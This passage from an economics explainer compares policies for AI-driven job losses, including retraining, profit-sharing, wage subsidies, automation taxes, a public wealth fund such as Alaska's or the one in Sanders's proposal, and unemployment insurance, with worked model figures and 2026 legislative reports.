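Retraining helps by raising displaced workers' pay in their next jobs. If they recover $60 of every $100 in lost wages instead of $30, the sector loses $20 in sales for each automated task instead of $35. Firms still automate about 67 percent of their tasks, but the share that maximises their joint profit rises from 35 to 50 percent, so excess automation falls from 30 percentage points to 17. Workers' income rises to about $73 per task.

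The calculation assumes that better jobs exist and that training leads to them. American training programmes have a mixed record, and people need an income while they study. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) reports that many of the recent bills in Congress would create training programmes. The Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026) describes a proposal by Ron Wyden, the committee's senior Democrat, that would also pay "Transition Wages" to people displaced by AI while they study.

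With profit-sharing, a firm gives its workers part of what automation earns. No firm in the model would do this voluntarily, because workers spend only half of each shared dollar in the sector and the firm receives a seventh of that, about 7 cents. Even a law that made firms share everything would help only a little. Workers would still spend half of the money elsewhere, and each firm would act as if it lost only a quarter of the sales its layoffs cost the sector. The table compares the policies in the seven-firm example.

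| Policy | Share of tasks automated | Excess over the joint optimum |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 30 points |
| Basic income or profit tax | 65% | 30 points |
| Sharing 20% of profits | 64.5% | 29.5 points |
| Sharing all profits | 61% | 26 points |
| Retraining that doubles recovered wages | 67% | 17 points |
| Automation tax of $30 | 35% | 0 points |

Profit-sharing also usually benefits the people who still work for the firm. It would help dismissed workers only if the law let them keep their shares.

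In an April policy paper, OpenAI suggested a four-day week without a pay cut and incentives for firms to keep and retrain their staff (Fortune (2026)). The shorter week makes labour more expensive unless people produce as much in four days as in five. If a task that cost $100 in wages now costs $125, automating it saves $95 instead of $70, and each of the seven firms automates about 89 percent of its tasks. If AI helps workers produce 25 percent more per hour, the cost per task doesn't change, and workers take the gain as free time.

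### Subsidies for employing people

A government can make workers cheaper to employ instead of making AI more expensive. Fornaro and Wolf propose that it pay part of firms' wage bills, or cut taxes on labour, and recover the money from the owners of capital. In their model, the subsidy both supports demand and holds down prices, which an interest rate cut cannot do.

In the paper's example, automation reduces workers' share of output from 60 to 57 percent. With a 5 percent wage subsidy, firms spend 57, the government pays 3, and workers receive 57 ÷ 0.95 = 60. If owners spend 40 despite the tax, workers and owners together buy all 100 units of output, and the 7 percent slump disappears.

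The subsidy could also prevent the 2.2 percent jump in prices in the simulation's first year, when real wages have to fall. If the government covers about 2.2 percent of wages, firms' labor costs fall without a rise in prices, and workers keep their purchasing power. A 5 percent subsidy would push prices down by nearly 3 percent, so the subsidy's size and timing matter.

Fornaro and Wolf assume that the subsidy is too small to change which tasks machines do. Workers cost about 1.3 times as much as machines at the newly automated tasks, so firms would give those tasks back to people only if the subsidy exceeded about 23 percent. A smaller subsidy leads firms to hire more people for the remaining work, so the policy suits modest automation. If workers' share of output fell to 5 percent, as in the collapse Imas describes, restoring it to 60 percent would take a subsidy of about 92 percent.

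The main drawback is that firms collect the subsidy for people they would have employed anyway. A 5 percent subsidy on all American wages would cost roughly $700 billion a year. In the model this is less wasteful than it sounds, because the purpose is to move income to people who spend it, whether or not they would have kept their jobs. This only works if the owners pay the matching tax. A government that cut payroll taxes without replacing the revenue would have to borrow, and find another way to pay for Social Security and Medicare.

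A subsidy's effect on investment also depends on the state of the economy. At full employment, workers' extra spending leads the central bank to raise interest rates, and firms invest less. In a slump, the same spending makes investment more attractive. With American unemployment at 4 percent, a large subsidy now would probably slow investment, though it might also reduce inflation.

### A public wealth fund

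If most income comes from capital, spreading ownership of capital could maintain people's purchasing power. Imas favours a public fund that holds shares in companies and pays dividends to every citizen. The dividends would grow with AI's profits, so they would be largest if automation shifted the most income from wages to profits. Imas thinks AI could shrink the economy through a shortage of demand or a shortage of capital, and he argues that the dividends would prevent both by giving people more money to spend and invest.

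Citizens could not sell their stakes. Otherwise some people would lose them through an emergency, a bad decision or fraud, and would then have neither wages nor capital. Imas accepts that this is somewhat paternalistic, and a family facing eviction might reasonably prefer the cash.

Alaska set up a fund of this kind in 1976 with income from its oil and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982, usually between $1,000 and $2,000 in recent years. In *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (2022), the economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the dividend had not reduced the share of Alaskans with jobs, although more of them worked part-time. The effect on spending was smaller than one would expect from the argument about purchasing power. In *Excess Sensitivity of High-Income Consumers* (2018), Lorenz Kueng estimated that households spent about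 25 cents of each dividend dollar on services and everyday goods within three months, and that richer households spent a larger share of it than poorer ones.

Alaska also shows that a stake nobody can sell is not entirely safe. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker cut the dividend roughly in half to help close a budget gap. Alaska already owned the oil, an advantage other governments lack. A national fund would have to obtain its shares from somebody.

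Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, introduced a bill in June that would impose a one-time tax of 50 percent on the stock of the largest AI companies and put the shares in a public fund (PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026)). It would cover companies with at least $200 million in yearly revenue and give the government equal representation on their boards, as 杨 (2026) reported in *美参议员桑德斯：对美国大型AI公司一次性征收50%股权税*. The fund would pay dividends and also pay for housing and other public needs, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026).

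McNeal (2026), in *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands*, estimates the fund at about $7 trillion, with a first dividend of 5 percent, or $1,000 a person. That is $350 billion a year, about 1 percent of GDP. If recipients spent 70 cents of each dollar, consumption would rise by $245 billion. But the companies' present owners would lose $7 trillion in wealth, and if they spent 2 cents less for each dollar lost, consumption would fall by $140 billion. The net gain would be $105 billion, about 0.3 percent of GDP.

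The fund could also have trouble raising the cash. The largest technology companies are spending more on equipment and buildings than their businesses bring in, so they cannot pay dividends on that scale. The fund would have to sell shares or borrow, at least at first. Its value would fall whenever AI shares did.

Investors would object that a government which takes half of a company once might do it again. A one-time tax avoids discouraging future investment only if people believe it will not be repeated. A government that relied partly on AI profits might also hesitate to regulate the companies that earned them. Sanders answers that voting shares would give the public more control over AI, including the power to block harmful decisions.

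AI companies have endorsed a milder version. OpenAI's paper proposes a nationally managed fund that AI companies would help finance (Fortune, 2026). It also mentions taxes related to automated labour and worker support that starts automatically. Sam Altman, the chief executive, called the paper a starting point (The Next Web, *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund*, 2026), and by June the company had received more than 400 responses (OpenAI, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, 2026). If companies choose how much to contribute, a fund costs them less than a tax that slows automation, because they can still replace as many workers as they like.

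### Ordinary unemployment insurance and stimulus

A simpler view is that the government needs no new policy. When workers lose their jobs, unemployment insurance replaces part of their wages, and if spending still falls, Congress can send out cheques or cut taxes. If unemployment rose to the Citrini memo's 10.2 percent, paying each of the 10.5 million additional jobless people $500 a week for a year would cost about $270 billion, or 0.8 percent of GDP. Congress approved roughly $5 trillion of relief during the pandemic, so it could afford both this and a large stimulus.

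The argument for unemployment insurance is strong when the demand shortfall is temporary. The benefits go to people who have just lost income and will spend most of what they receive. Unlike basic income, unemployment insurance also raises the share of lost wages that displaced workers recover, which narrows the gap in the sector model. Nobody has to decide whether AI caused a layoff.

Unemployment insurance works less well if the loss of income is permanent. Most states pay benefits for at most 26 weeks, and someone who moves from a $180,000 job to a $45,000 one receives nothing once they are working. Wage insurance, which covers part of the difference between an old wage and a new one, would help, though it could weaken the incentive to look for a better job. Repeated stimulus adds to government debt, and the interest goes largely to the people who save the most.

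Unemployment insurance also doesn't cover young graduates, who have no lost job to claim for, and the evidence of AI's effects is strongest for them. Wyden's draft Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act, which the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer co-sponsors, would pay an allowance to jobseekers outside that system, such as gig workers. It would also set minimum benefits. A companion draft would tax data centre operators to fund help for workers.

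CBS News reports that benefits under Wyden's bill would last up to 52 weeks if the unemployment rate jumped. Casar's tax rate would also rise with unemployment. Both would respond automatically to mass layoffs, but they could miss a slower decline in work, because people who leave the labour force don't count as unemployed. A trigger based on the share of working-age adults who have jobs would be more likely to detect such a decline.
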